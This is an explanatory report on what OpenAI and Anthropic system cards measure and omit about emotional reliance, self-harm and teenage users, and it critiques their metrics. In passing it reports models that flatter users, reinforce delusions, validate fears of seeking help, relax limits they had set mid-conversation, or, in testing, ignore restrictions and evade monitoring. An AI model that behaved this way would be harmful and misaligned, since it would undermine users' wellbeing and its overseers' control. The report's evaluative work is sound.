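# What AI companies' system cards say and leave out about emotional reliance and other societal risks

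## What system cards are and what emotional reliance means

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, the risks it knows about and its safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use that name. Google publishes "model cards", and Microsoft provides similar information in its Transparency Notes. The developer's own staff write the card and mostly report tests they ran themselves. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some.

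Developers normally publish a card with the model, though they also revise and add to their cards later. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 shows that the company relabelled several charts and fixed an error in its description of one result two days after publication. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on October 27, 2025, more than three weeks after it had switched ChatGPT to the updated model that the addendum covers.

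### From two pages to three hundred

The format is older than ChatGPT. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. They gave a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments as examples, and their main concern was bias. Commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this came out only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had spoken up. A model card would therefore state what the model was and was not for, how the developer had tested it, and how the results differed by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers and the people a model affects, who might use the card "to pursue remedies".

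Researchers at Meta widened the idea four years later. A product such as a news feed runs on several models and many flows of data, so *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed "System Cards" that would describe these parts and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented the cards as help for everyday users. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram.

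OpenAI and Anthropic kept the name but use it for a long technical report on one model's abilities, failures and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The card for Fable 5 runs to 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong by a writer who reads every major card but skipped parts of this one. Small developers have the opposite problem of reporting too little. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected some 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had any section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of one another.

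People act on what system cards contain. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that buyers and policymakers rarely test a model themselves and rely on the developer's published results when they decide whether to adopt it. A card can also have legal weight. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before they release or modify one, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. A system card can serve as that report, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The risk assessments that the law requires in the report cover catastrophic risk.

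### What counts as emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means attachment to or dependence on a chatbot that harms a user's wellbeing, relationships or ability to cope. OpenAI raised the possibility in its 2024 system card for the model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguished healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

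Some researchers use the words differently, which makes numbers hard to compare. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "emotional reliance" neutrally to mean turning to an AI for comfort and help managing one's feelings. They use "overreliance" for the worrying kind, which grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or erodes a person's autonomy. They call the resulting harm to the person "relational harm".

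Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, excluding transcripts that were pure role-play. At least one behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. A developer that counted every sign of overreliance as harm would therefore overcount harm about sixfold in this sample, but counting only harm visible in the text would miss any that occurred after the user closed the app. The participants had sought out a companion app and agreed to share their chats, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT.

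Much emotional use of chatbots is not emotional reliance. According to surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Someone who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam, and then sits the exam, has received support, and someone who chats with a Replika character most evenings and still sees friends has a companion. Nguyen and colleagues say that affection and even intimacy toward an AI can be meaningful to a person without undermining their wellbeing, and that the amount of use alone doesn't determine whether someone is emotionally reliant.

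Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. It may well feed emotional reliance, but either can occur without the other. A model can praise bad code written by a programmer who has no emotional attachment to the model, and a lonely user can come to depend on a model that often disagrees with them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies as separate areas of work.

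With reinforced delusions, the problem is a false belief that the model affirms. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user thinks that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts, and OpenAI wants the model to say plainly that no aircraft can do that. Acute suicide risk is an immediate danger that can arise in a person's first conversation with a chatbot, and the person needs to reach a crisis line or another human being soon.

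OpenAI estimated the size of each group in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and one condition can lead to another. Nguyen and colleagues recount the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he grew deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. If that is what happened, a safety test for suicidal messages alone would have detected only the last stage of a much longer process.

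### Diffuse harm and catastrophic capability

Emotional reliance is a diffuse harm, meaning one that is small or uncertain in each case, spread over many people, and visible mainly in aggregate or over time. For example, a man might start talking to a chatbot every night after a break-up and by spring have stopped returning two friends' calls, even if all the chatbot's replies were kind and sensible.

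A catastrophic capability is an ability that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage. For example, a model has the capability Anthropic calls "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 is also a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a decision on release.

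The two differ first in time scale. Building a weapon might take a group many months, but the model's ability to help them is set by the time its training ends. Emotional reliance develops later, as a person uses a product over weeks or longer. Sometimes it shows only when the product goes away. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. Even researchers who look for long chat histories have trouble getting them. Of the people who donated chats to the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used, 63 had usable timestamps. Their histories spanned 92 days on average, but the median was a tenth of a day.

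The victims also differ, because a biological weapon would mostly kill people who had never used the model, while emotional reliance hurts the user and perhaps the people close to them. One malicious user could be enough to cause a weapons disaster, but emotional reliance becomes a social problem when it affects many people. For every 100 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% comes to 150,000 people a week with signs of heightened attachment, and an unknown fraction of them are worse off for it. A developer can therefore ask whether a model has a weapons capability at all, but for emotional reliance it has to ask how often it occurs, how severe it is, and how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

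To check for CB-1, Anthropic had experts plan attacks with the help of a model version that had its safeguards removed, then rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). It also ran automated virology tasks on which it counts any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, and treats this one as though it had. It also plans to retire a test on evading DNA screening, because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work in a laboratory. Still, the capability Anthropic is testing for can be examined before release, when nothing like the man's winter of nightly conversations has happened yet. A trial with volunteers before release could reproduce part of that experience, if the developer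 were willing to wait as long as reliance takes to form.

### How developers and researchers measure

Nearly every safety result in a card comes from a behavioural test, which scores what the model says or does. OpenAI's addendum includes one for emotional reliance, in which the company gives the model a set of difficult messages and checks each answer against its policy on unhealthy dependence. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing the policy forbids. The updated model scored 0.976, so about 2.4% of its answers failed. OpenAI built the set around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The score therefore doesn't show what share of users get bad answers, and the test doesn't measure whether users come to harm.

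Some behavioural tests run over a whole conversation, usually with another language model as a simulated user. At Anthropic, policy experts describe a persona with its aims and tactics, an older Claude model writes that persona's messages, and the result is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. These tests catch some failures that build up over many turns, but they cannot show whether a real person would spend their evenings with the model or neglect friends. Anthropic has recognised the limits of simulated people in another field. It tested whether its model could run a manipulative influence campaign and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

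The judge is often a language model as well. This automated grader checks whether each response meets a written policy or rubric, which makes it possible to score thousands of answers. How far to trust it depends on the rubric and on how well its verdicts match those of people. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in at least one set-up, open-source models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 overreliance behaviours when checked against human annotators. But human raters also disagree with one another. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

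Outcome measures track how lonely users are, how much time they spend with other people, and how dependent they have become, usually through questionnaires. A scale that appears in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, includes the item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures how far people agree that they are "deeply emotionally dependent" on interacting with the AI. Such answers depend on how honestly and accurately people see themselves, but they are at least about the person at risk. Reuel and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluations of a model's own properties from evaluations of its effects on people and society. Their survey of 186 developer reports covered only the model's own properties, and even there they found the reporting sparse and often superficial.

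Prevalence is the share of users or conversations in which a problem occurs during a stated period. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is a prevalence estimate, and when a problem is this rare, small detection errors can badly distort the estimate. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are emotionally reliant, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 11,500 people, and a developer that counts the flags will report a prevalence more than seven times too high. Missing real cases lowers the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false flags and missed cases, and says that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. A fall from one year to the next could therefore mean that users are better off or that the company has changed its detector.

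Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to have access to confidential material, and they include addiction to AI among the risks to audit. Even if the published scores are accurate, readers need a stated threshold to interpret them. Anthropic printed its 0.80 threshold next to its virology results, so anyone can see that the model exceeded it. OpenAI's addendum gives no pass mark for emotional reliance, so an outsider can't tell whether a score of 0.776 or 0.976 would count as a failure.

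## What OpenAI's cards report about emotional reliance

OpenAI first discussed emotional reliance in a system card in August 2024 and published its first score for it almost fifteen months later. Since then, the company has changed the test, added a separate one for teenagers, and launched an always-on agent whose appendix contains no test of emotional reliance.

### The GPT-4o card, August 2024

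GPT-4o could listen and talk, and answered in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) suggested that a humanlike voice might lead people to attribute human qualities to the model (anthropomorphization) and to trust it more than they should. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model. The card's one example is "This is our last day together."

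OpenAI thought these remarks looked benign but needed study over longer periods and with more varied users. Its own testing included little of either. More than 100 outside "red teamers", people who probe a model for failures, worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, and the first group had only single exchanges with it. The testers' job was to find faults, and a tester who says goodbye to a chatbot on the last day of an assignment may well be joking.

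The discussion of possible effects is better than the evidence. OpenAI wrote that people might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It also worried that the model could affect users' manners, because it lets them interrupt at any time. In particular, it noted that combining memory with the ability to carry out tasks makes the product attractive but could also make people dependent on it. The section includes no metric. At the end, OpenAI says it intends to study emotional reliance further, but gives no date or study design.

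Other parts of the card show that OpenAI could measure a model's effects when it wanted to. It ran 22 evaluations on health, which the card lists with emotional reliance under "societal impacts". To find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change political preferences, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races, compared the model's effect with that of human speakers, and surveyed participants again a week later. It had set the thresholds for low and medium risk in advance. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks from its models, then covered persuasion and three other risks, but not emotional reliance. A week is probably too short for reliance to form, but OpenAI could have run a similar study for longer.

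### The October 2025 addendum

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The October 27 addendum contains two such benchmarks, one for emotional reliance and one for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

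For both emotional reliance and mental health, OpenAI reports a "not_unsafe" score, the share of replies to deliberately hard cases in which an automated grader finds nothing forbidden. Between the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health.

OpenAI had neither test when it launched the August version, and scored that version afterwards for comparison. People were therefore using a model that failed about half of these cases before OpenAI had a benchmark to measure the failures. None of the eleven older categories in the same table, such as hate and illicit advice, improved by more than 0.125. The two new categories improved by 0.469 and 0.653, which suggests that OpenAI aimed the update at them and that it worked, at least on conversations like those in the test.

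The way OpenAI chose the cases also affects the size of the jump. The company built the set around failures of its existing models, so the set overrepresents their weaknesses, and a conversation that only the October version would mishandle had little chance of getting in. Luck in the selection can't explain the whole gap, since the August version still failed half the cases when OpenAI ran it on the finished set. But the October version would probably score much lower on a new set built from its own failures.

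The addendum also doesn't state whether the October version had trained on similar conversations. OpenAI discloses more about some of its other tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI built one test, of whether the model accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer, after training had finished. For a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not generated any training data. The card includes no such statement about its emotional reliance test. It does state that OpenAI's simulated-user evaluations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", which suggests that OpenAI uses those results to guide the development of its models. That is a sensible way to use a test, but it makes the score weaker evidence about conversations that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

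The score also doesn't penalize excessive caution, so a model that answered every mention of loneliness with a hotline number and a change of subject could score a perfect 1.0. OpenAI knows about this problem. In the GPT-4o card, it paired its general safety score with a score for needless refusals, and in the Astra card it plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests. But the addendum doesn't measure whether the October version was still useful to lonely people.

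### Three figures for one update

OpenAI writes at the start of the addendum that the October update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. In a blog post published the same day, it reported that clinicians found 42% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. For mental health, the reduction was 39% in a sample of 677, as quoted in the commentary *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. On the addendum's own emotional reliance test, failures fell by 95%.

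These numbers measure different things, so they can both be right. The 95% comes from an automated grader scoring replies to hard cases, and it is relative to the GPT-5 of seven weeks earlier. A reply fails that test only if it contains something the policy forbids. The 65% to 80% is the estimated drop, across several areas of mental health, in how often the model in use gives a reply that doesn't fully comply with what OpenAI wants, which is a stricter standard. If a user writes that they have stopped seeing friends because ChatGPT understands them better, a warm reply that never mentions the friends might break no rule and still fall short of what OpenAI wants.

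The clinicians' 42% is measured against GPT-4o, while the automated grader's 95% is measured against the August version of GPT-5, a newer model. The gap between the two figures therefore can't be attributed to the judge alone. To show whether clinicians are stricter than the automated grader, OpenAI would have to give both the same replies and publish both sets of verdicts. The addendum contains no such comparison. The clinicians also agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

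None of the three percentages shows how often ChatGPT gives a bad reply. An 80% reduction could take the rate from 50% to 10% or from 0.5% to 0.1%. OpenAI's prevalence estimates from the same day don't provide this rate either, because they count users who show signs of attachment rather than the replies those users receive.

### From single replies to simulated users

In the same blog post, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future model releases. Of its commitments on the subject, this is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has mostly kept it, though with a different test. According to dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

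OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, no longer includes emotional reliance or mental health among the eight categories in its main table of difficult single replies. OpenAI explains there that it has merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore", but it doesn't mention the two missing categories. The table therefore has no score to compare with the earlier 0.976, and an outsider can't tell how GPT-5.6 would do on the conversations used to test GPT-5 in October. There may be a good reason for the change, since a test on which a model already scores 0.976 can show little further improvement, and OpenAI has stopped using other benchmarks once its models had come close to the maximum.

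OpenAI now tests its models in conversations with a simulated user. It was running these multi-turn tests by July 2026, since the July card has a section for them. In the older tests, the dialogue is fixed and the grader looks at the last reply. In the new ones, the simulated user responds to whatever the tested model has just written and tries to draw out a reply that breaks the policy. The grader checks all of the tested model's messages, and the score is the share that pass, so one bad reply in a long conversation barely lowers it.

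The simulated conversations are an improvement for emotional reliance in particular, because a model might respond sensibly to a user's first declaration of love and then, forty messages later, agree that nobody else understands the user. The old test could catch that only if someone had written the forty messages in advance. But OpenAI doesn't publish how long the simulated conversations run.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 6 update, has a full set of results. The update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, with new versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. The table below gives the three multi-turn scores and the emotional reliance row from the separate test for users under 18.

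| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Multi-turn, mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Multi-turn, self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
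| Under 18, emotional reliance | not given | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Sol did worse than the June model it replaced on all four rows. For emotional reliance in the multi-turn test, the share of bad messages rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable and treats only the worse result on self-harm as statistically significant.

That may be right, but readers can't check it, because the card omits both the number of conversations and the margin of error for these scores. If messages were independent, a difference this large would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with about 240 messages from each model. But messages within a conversation are not independent, because a model that has started to play along tends to continue, so OpenAI could have collected many more than 240 and still be unsure. In that case, the test is too small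 to detect a tripling of bad replies, which is a serious weakness in a safety test. OpenAI does print 95% confidence intervals beside the Astra card's jailbreak scores.

The emotional reliance scores are also surprisingly high given how OpenAI describes the test. It says it made the conversations deliberately difficult and that the scores reflect this. The self-harm scores do reflect that difficulty, starting at 0.816, but even GPT-5.3 Instant, the oldest model in the table, scored 0.987 on emotional reliance. Either that model already handled emotional reliance very well or the simulated users didn't push hard enough.

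The table also suggests that safety work on one model may not fully carry over to the next, though the pattern could be noise. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower on emotional reliance than its predecessor and recovered with the May update, but the model that replaced it scored low again. The self-harm score also rose sharply in June and fell back in August. If safety work doesn't fully carry over, users get the weakest version in the weeks after a launch, and a card that compares a new model only with its immediate predecessor would not show a slow decline made up of steps too small to be individually significant.

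In August, OpenAI also reported on tests with live users. It said it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance "during online experimentation", but gave no figures. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The Astra card followed four weeks later, and its section on the multi-turn tests includes no findings from that investigation.

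### Bad replies in ordinary traffic

OpenAI estimates how often a new model will break its policies in everyday use, and this estimate comes closer to what users experience than any test built from hard cases. For the July card, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%.

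At that rate, even one reply per user each week would produce 200,000 such responses, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT weekly. The real number depends on how much people write and which model answers them.

In its forecast, OpenAI tested each category for change at the 10% level and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten would appear to change by chance alone. It also warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. The new model rewrites only the last reply, so the method can't show whether a conversation would drift over many turns under that model's influence. In its discussion of the results, OpenAI gives a rate for mental health but none for emotional reliance. That rate would be more useful to outsiders than another score above 0.96.

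### Teenagers

The August 2026 card was the first with dedicated tests for users under 18. Emotional reliance is one of the six categories tested, along with sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The rules for teenagers are stricter than those for adults. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need more support, the model should point them towards parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust. The model should not encourage an exclusive or dependency-forming relationship with users of any age.

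Emotional reliance was the only one of the six categories in which Sol scored below the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, at 0.921 against 0.937. OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Scores rose from 0.635 to 0.808 for eating disorders and from 0.725 to 0.865 for age-restricted goods.

OpenAI applies these rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and it tested Astra with the under-18 protections on. The scores therefore apply only when the system has recognised that a user is a teenager. A fifteen-year-old it mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules, and how often that happens matters to a parent at least as much as the difference between 0.921 and 0.937. Some of the protections are also outside the model, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break after long use. The scores cover only the model's replies, so they don't measure whether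 teenagers take a break when reminded.

### Astra and the dots

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in the multi-turn tests, and in all six under-18 categories. OpenAI renamed the metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe", but for the multi-turn tests it still means the share of the model's messages that don't violate policy. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22. Their multi-turn results did not differ significantly from those of their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but GPT-6 Sol improved in all six under-18 categories, and GPT-6 Luna in all but self-harm.

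A week later OpenAI added an appendix on dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer. They handle recurring jobs and follow up with the user through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of them attacks, to see whether they would leak data or divert payments. It also reran several of Astra's alignment tests with a simulated clock and time budgets of up to a year, to check whether a long-running agent would start to ignore restrictions. The appendix has no test for emotional reliance or mental health, and refers readers to the results for Astra.

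OpenAI's 2025 promise covered model releases, and the company tested Astra, the model behind both dots and ordinary chats. Those tests begin with a user who opens a conversation, whereas a dot can send the first message and remembers its earlier work for that person. In 2024 OpenAI named memory combined with the ability to carry out tasks as a possible cause of dependence, and dots have both. OpenAI can fairly argue that most people will use dots for errands. Still, the simulated year shows that it takes persistence seriously as a security problem, and a similar set-up could have tested how a dot behaves towards someone who has begun to depend on it.

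### The cards since October

OpenAI's next two publications kept the under-18 and multi-turn tests and added MentalHealthBench, a broader test on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) both have sections for all three. OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench in September, with help from more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which OpenAI thinks earlier evaluations focused on too heavily. That range suits emotional reliance, which usually builds up without any emergency. The benchmark is also open, so outsiders can run it.

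OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, puts the assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities straight after the section on internal deployment. In the Astra card, that assessment came near the end of the main text, after model safety, health and alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven points that open the GPT-6.2 card: hacking ability, AI self-improvement, alignment, resistance to jailbreaks, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring, and protection against rivals who copy the model through its outputs. None of them concerns emotional reliance or teenagers. The Astra card also opened with seven points, and the last included better protection for users under 18. The emphasis has changed, but this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped a test.

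OpenAI warns in several cards that readers should not generally compare a score with one from an earlier card, because policies, graders and datasets change. The emotional reliance scores of 0.976 from October 2025, 0.961 from August 2026 and 0.921 for teenagers come from three different tests, so they don't form a trend. Readers can safely compare scores only within a single card, where OpenAI chooses which older models to include.

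### What the cards leave out

OpenAI describes its policy on emotional reliance in general terms, and the cards link to the Model Spec, its public document on how models should behave. The sections on these tests don't give the wording of the rules the grader applies. That wording matters in hard cases, such as "I'm always here for you", which could be ordinary kindness or could encourage dependence. Someone who disagrees with the grader's verdict needs to know which rule it was applying.

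The cards also leave out the conversations. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for withholding them, since it derives many from real users' chats, and a published test can end up in a model's training data. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold conversations with simulated users. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published more than 50,000 simulated conversations in August 2026, along with the personas, the grading rubrics and over a million verdicts. OpenAI and Anthropic helped by sharing anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support.

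Transluce studied suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania, so its results don't test OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance. They do support the claim that models have improved on delusions. The newest models from several companies reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for an older group that included GPT-4o. The range among the newest models is also far wider than any in OpenAI's table.

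OpenAI's mental health evaluation of October 2025 had more than 1,000 conversations, according to the company blog post that *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes. The addendum doesn't give a number of conversations, and neither do the sections on the multi-turn tests in the August and Astra cards.

The accuracy of the grader is a bigger omission, because when scores are this close to 1, small grading errors can greatly distort the failure rate. In October 2025, 2.4% of replies failed on emotional reliance. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable replies and caught every bad one, the true failure rate would be about 0.4%. If it never flagged an acceptable reply but missed a fifth of the bad ones, the true rate would be 3%. OpenAI should report how often the grader's flags are correct and what share of bad replies it misses, as it did in the GPT-4o card for a classifier that checks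 whether the model is speaking in an approved voice. In English, 96% of that classifier's flags were correct, and it missed no violations.

The cards' results on emotional reliance also include no measures of outcomes for users, such as whether they became lonelier, saw less of their friends or found it harder to stop using the models. OpenAI was already comparing models on live users in August 2026 and could have asked some of them about these outcomes. The only result it published from that work was that undesirable responses did not increase.

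## What Anthropic, Google and other developers report

Anthropic gives no score for emotional reliance in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026. The mental health section is about four pages long and covers suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. By comparison, the card has 27 pages on the model's welfare and 45 on catastrophic risks and hacking. Elsewhere it includes measures of sycophancy and reinforced delusions. Anthropic's best evidence on emotional reliance comes from studies of real conversations that it published separately.

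### Suicide and self-harm

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested how the model handles suicide and self-harm in two settings. The first was the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, with no system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation begins). The second was claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, with a near-final version of the system prompt its customers would get.

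On single messages that might indicate risk, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time through the API and every time on claude.ai. But in conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of those through the API (± 14 percentage points) and 94% of those on claude.ai (± 7).

Part of the drop from 99.3% to 60% comes from a stricter standard for conversations. A single reply passes if it doesn't help with the harm, whereas a conversation has to satisfy a written rubric throughout. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. In other areas of testing, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

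The experts also read the conversations about self-harm and found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm such as holding ice cubes, a practice clinicians dispute. But it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, validated users' fears about seeking help, or mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services.

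That last weakness also matters for emotional reliance, because a user who becomes more wary of helplines has one more reason to keep talking to Claude instead. Anthropic found such statements only in replies that also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards human support, but it still counts them as undesirable.

Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to stop the model describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem. The 94% may therefore reflect fixes for the kinds of conversation in the test. The 60% matters more for apps that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar instructions, but doesn't say how many do. The tests also left out some protections that Anthropic applies in production, such as automated monitoring during a conversation, so results for users may be better than either number.

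Claude's 60% can't be compared directly with the 0.901 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on OpenAI's self-harm test, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts whole conversations. If a model passed 90% of its messages and its failures were independent, it would get through a five-message conversation without a failure only 59% of the time. Real failures cluster, so the true share would be higher, but the difference in counting alone could account for much of the gap.

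Anthropic's way of counting would suit emotional reliance better, because nine sensible replies don't make up for one in the same conversation that tells a lonely man nobody else will ever understand him.

The margins of error are too wide to rank Anthropic's own models. Through the API, Mythos 5 scored 54% and Opus 5 scored 69%, compared with 60% for Fable 5.1.

### Claude as a confidant

The card's closest remark to emotional reliance is in its section on disordered eating. Anthropic scores single replies in that section, and the model responded harmlessly to 95.7% of risky requests through the API and 99.4% on claude.ai. For longer conversations, Anthropic relies on its experts to read them and publishes no score.

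The experts found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise unconditional availability or "present itself as a confidant for sensitive disclosures". Anthropic welcomes the change because Claude can offer only limited help and users may now also look elsewhere. It adds that such statements rarely contribute directly to disordered eating.

OpenAI's system cards don't make clear whether "I'm always here for you" breaks the company's rules on emotional reliance. Anthropic's remark is clearer, since the company treats a promise of unconditional availability as something to reduce even when it does no immediate damage.

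Anthropic says only "less likely" and gives no further detail, so nobody outside the company can check whether the next model keeps the improvement. The finding also comes from conversations about food and weight. A model that is careful not to pose as the only confidant of someone with an eating disorder may still do so with a lonely widower who writes every evening. Anthropic could measure this by counting these promises in a fixed set of conversations, including some with users who are lonely but do not have an eating disorder.

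Anthropic also reports no separate results on emotional reliance among teenagers. It restricts claude.ai to adults and requires companies that serve minors through the API to add safeguards. This makes a separate test for teenagers less urgent for Anthropic than for OpenAI, though some teenagers will lie about their age.

### What the behavioural audit measures

The card's broadest behavioural test is an automated audit in which one Claude model investigates another. Anthropic wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions by hand. An investigator model acts out the scenarios, playing the user and often simulating the tools, and a judge model scores each session on several dozen dimensions. Each tested model goes through about 4,100 sessions.

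Several dimensions that Anthropic measures overlap with emotional reliance. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. It treats encouragement of user delusion as an extreme form of sycophancy involving a broader disconnection from reality. "Supporting user autonomy" means helping users act and decide independently, and "good for the user" means supporting their flourishing. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and about as likely to encourage delusions. On autonomy and on being good for the user, it often did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 5.

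None of the dimensions is attachment or dependence. The nearest is autonomy, but a model can support independent decisions without affecting how attached someone is. For example, if a woman asks Claude whether to take a job in another city, Claude might lay out the considerations, refuse to choose for her and score well on autonomy. That conversation wouldn't show whether she now brings every worry to Claude and has stopped phoning her sister.

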